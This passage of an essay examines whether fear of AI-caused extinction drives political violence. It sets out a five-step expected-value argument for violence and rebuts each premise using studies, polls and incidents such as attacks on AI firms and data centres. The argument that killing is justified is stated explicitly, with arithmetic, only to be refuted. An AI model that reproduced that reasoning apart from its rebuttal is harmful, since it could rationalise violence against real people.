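2. Lawful means of stopping it have failed or will fail.
3. The right act is the one with the highest expected value.
4. Some violent act would reduce the risk of extinction by enough to outweigh the harm it does.
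5. Therefore that violent act is right.

If the premises imply that violence is justified, a follower can draw that conclusion even when a leader disavows it. The arithmetic makes this easy. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a billion saves 8.2 lives in expectation, more than the one life an assassin takes. Nobody can detect a change that small, so a person who has already decided to kill can always persuade himself that he will save more lives than he takes. The killing might instead raise the risk by the same undetectable amount, which would mean 8.2 more deaths in expectation.

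Many advocates of alarm reply that violence would not achieve its aims. Killing the head of one AI company would leave its staff, computers and rivals in place. Politicians would also find it harder to meet campaigners, and companies would find it easier to present every critic as a threat. Historical evidence gives this view some support. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win territory, and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But those campaigns had very different aims from a campaign to regulate an industry, and some groups may have turned to violence because they were already losing.

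This reply defeats the fourth premise only as long as the evidence supports it, and some of it does not. In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that extreme tactics by one faction of a movement increased support for its moderate faction. The participants were reacting to descriptions of protest groups, not to a real killing. Even so, someone who rejects murder only because it would hurt the campaign has to reconsider whenever a new study comes out, so this reasoning is a poor safeguard against violence.

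A stronger reply is to reject the third premise. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when it would save more lives, and the law forbids it. Some philosophers who accept such limits make an exception when the stakes are high enough, and extinction seems as strong a candidate as any. But even they would normally require that the disaster be close, that the killing be very likely to prevent it, and that no less harmful act would suffice. A killing based on a disputed forecast meets none of these conditions.

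Yudkowsky himself gave a related reason in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people easily convince themselves that a harmful act would serve everyone, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their own reasoning before acting on it. The chance that someone makes this mistake grows with the size of the audience. If 1,000 people consider the question separately, and each has one chance in 1,000 of wrongly deciding that violence would help, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A rule against violence protects everyone from such mistakes if people follow it even when their own calculations favour breaking it.

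Advocates can also point out that the same five steps would apply to almost any grave cause. People who believe that abortion kills children think hundreds of thousands die every year in the United States alone, yet almost none of them attack clinics. Exame reports that CSIS found the movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power during the Cold War mostly peaceful, although its members also feared the end of civilisation. So belief in an enormous danger does not normally lead to violence, and it would be unfair to hold AI campaigners to a standard nobody applies to other movements. Still, opponents of abortion have murdered at least 11 people in attacks on American clinics and their staff since 1993. The comparison shows that any one believer is unlikely to become violent, but a movement can still include a few who kill.

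The second premise, that peaceful means have failed, deserves more attention than it gets because it is the one that changes with events. CSIS considers this belief an important route to political violence. One of its examples is the African National Congress in South Africa, which formed an armed wing in 1961, after police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. Campaigners against AI, by contrast, can vote, sue, protest and lobby, and several states have passed laws of the kind they wanted.

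People who praise AI can strengthen the same premise. Researchers interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive creates desperation. Someone who hears from one side that AI will kill everyone and from the other that nobody can stop it has heard two premises of the argument.

### Apocalyptic belief and the rate of violence

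Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the disaster he thought technology would bring. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and accepted violence as a way to stop it. The group's alleged victims include a landlord and a border patrol agent, not AI executives, so the case is weak evidence about whether fear of AI leads to violence.

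These examples are all of people who became violent. Testing whether apocalyptic belief makes violence more likely would also require counting the believers who did not. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expect the present world to end, yet they refuse even to serve in armies. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, too many for anyone to identify the few who are dangerous by this belief alone.

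The study of apocalyptic belief publicised by UBC comes closer to the question, but it measured support for extreme action against global dangers, which is much broader than violence. Surveys that do ask about violence can exaggerate support for it. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 4,904 people, which found that vague questions and inattentive answers had greatly inflated earlier results. The paper put support for partisan violence at 2.9 per cent, compared with a median of 18.5 per cent in earlier estimates. Inattention also made the link between support for violence and other traits look about four times as strong as it was. A reported correlation between expecting doom and approving of violence could therefore be much weaker in a more careful survey.

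The Altman case adds very little to this. In Politico's September poll, 17 per cent of American adults, or roughly 45 million people, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If one of them committed one attack in a year, the rate was one in 45 million. But with only one event, the usual statistical method puts the expected number of such attacks in a year like that one anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Even an exact rate would not show that the belief made attacks more likely unless we also knew how often similar people without the belief attack the heads of companies.

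Much of the hostility to AI has little to do with extinction. Residents in Indianapolis had objected to the data centre's use of water and electricity and to pollution. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* describes a township in Michigan whose officials received threats of dismemberment over a data centre that nobody had proposed. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, a CNN investigation found that police in dozens of communities had received more than 100 calls in a year about threats connected with data centres, and that almost none had led to violence. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI may create conditions for political violence by disrupting work, institutions and daily life. If so, some attacks would happen even if no one mentioned extinction.

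Some incidents are hard to classify. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) connects a break-in at an AI laboratory with the fear of an AI doomsday that had spread by September. But graffiti at the laboratory urged people to burn data centres, and many people oppose data centres for other reasons. CSIS found no organisation directing attacks and no sign that separate attackers were inspiring one another. It would change its assessment if attackers began to copy one another or if organised groups openly endorsed violence.

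Far more people responded to the September warnings by joining campaigns. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose from about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in to 681 in the week of Coxon's thread, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The same article reports that Emma, a 28-year-old bartender alarmed by both events, helped a group called Pull The Plug disrupt a technology industry dinner in London with a banner. She said she wanted to show people they don't have to feel powerless. Most people would call such a protest a nuisance at worst, and taking part may give frightened people an alternative to despair.

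### What a speaker can do

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and rely on facts instead of fear. That is sound advice about tone, but a researcher who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction can't use it to decide what to say, because what she believes to be the facts are frightening. Abrams counts Anthropic's warning about humans losing control of AI among her examples of apocalyptic talk, but it is hard to see how the company could have described that risk without mentioning loss of control.

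A speaker has more control over the second premise. She can say what lawful action has achieved, name the next bill or hearing, and avoid telling people that it is too late. If she thinks it is nearly too late, she can say so and still explain why an attack would make things worse. When she rejects violence, she should say that it is wrong as well as useless, since a listener who is told only that it doesn't work may think he has found the exception. She can also criticise what companies do without calling their executives murderers, which invites people to think about self-defence.

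Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed against technology, and other researchers warn in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* that spying on peaceful protesters and silencing reasonable concerns could push more people towards violence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* suggests that officials distinguish peaceful critics from potential attackers by looking for a specific target, the means to attack it and steps towards doing so, rather than for opposition to AI.

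People who run campaign forums can watch for the same signs. If Shapira remembers correctly, PauseAI's members publicly gave Moreno-Gama the right answer, but it did not stop him from doing what prosecutors allege. His parents say they had been trying to get him effective treatment. When someone writes that he may take matters into his own hands, a moderator can also contact him privately, urge him to get help, and call the police if he names a target.
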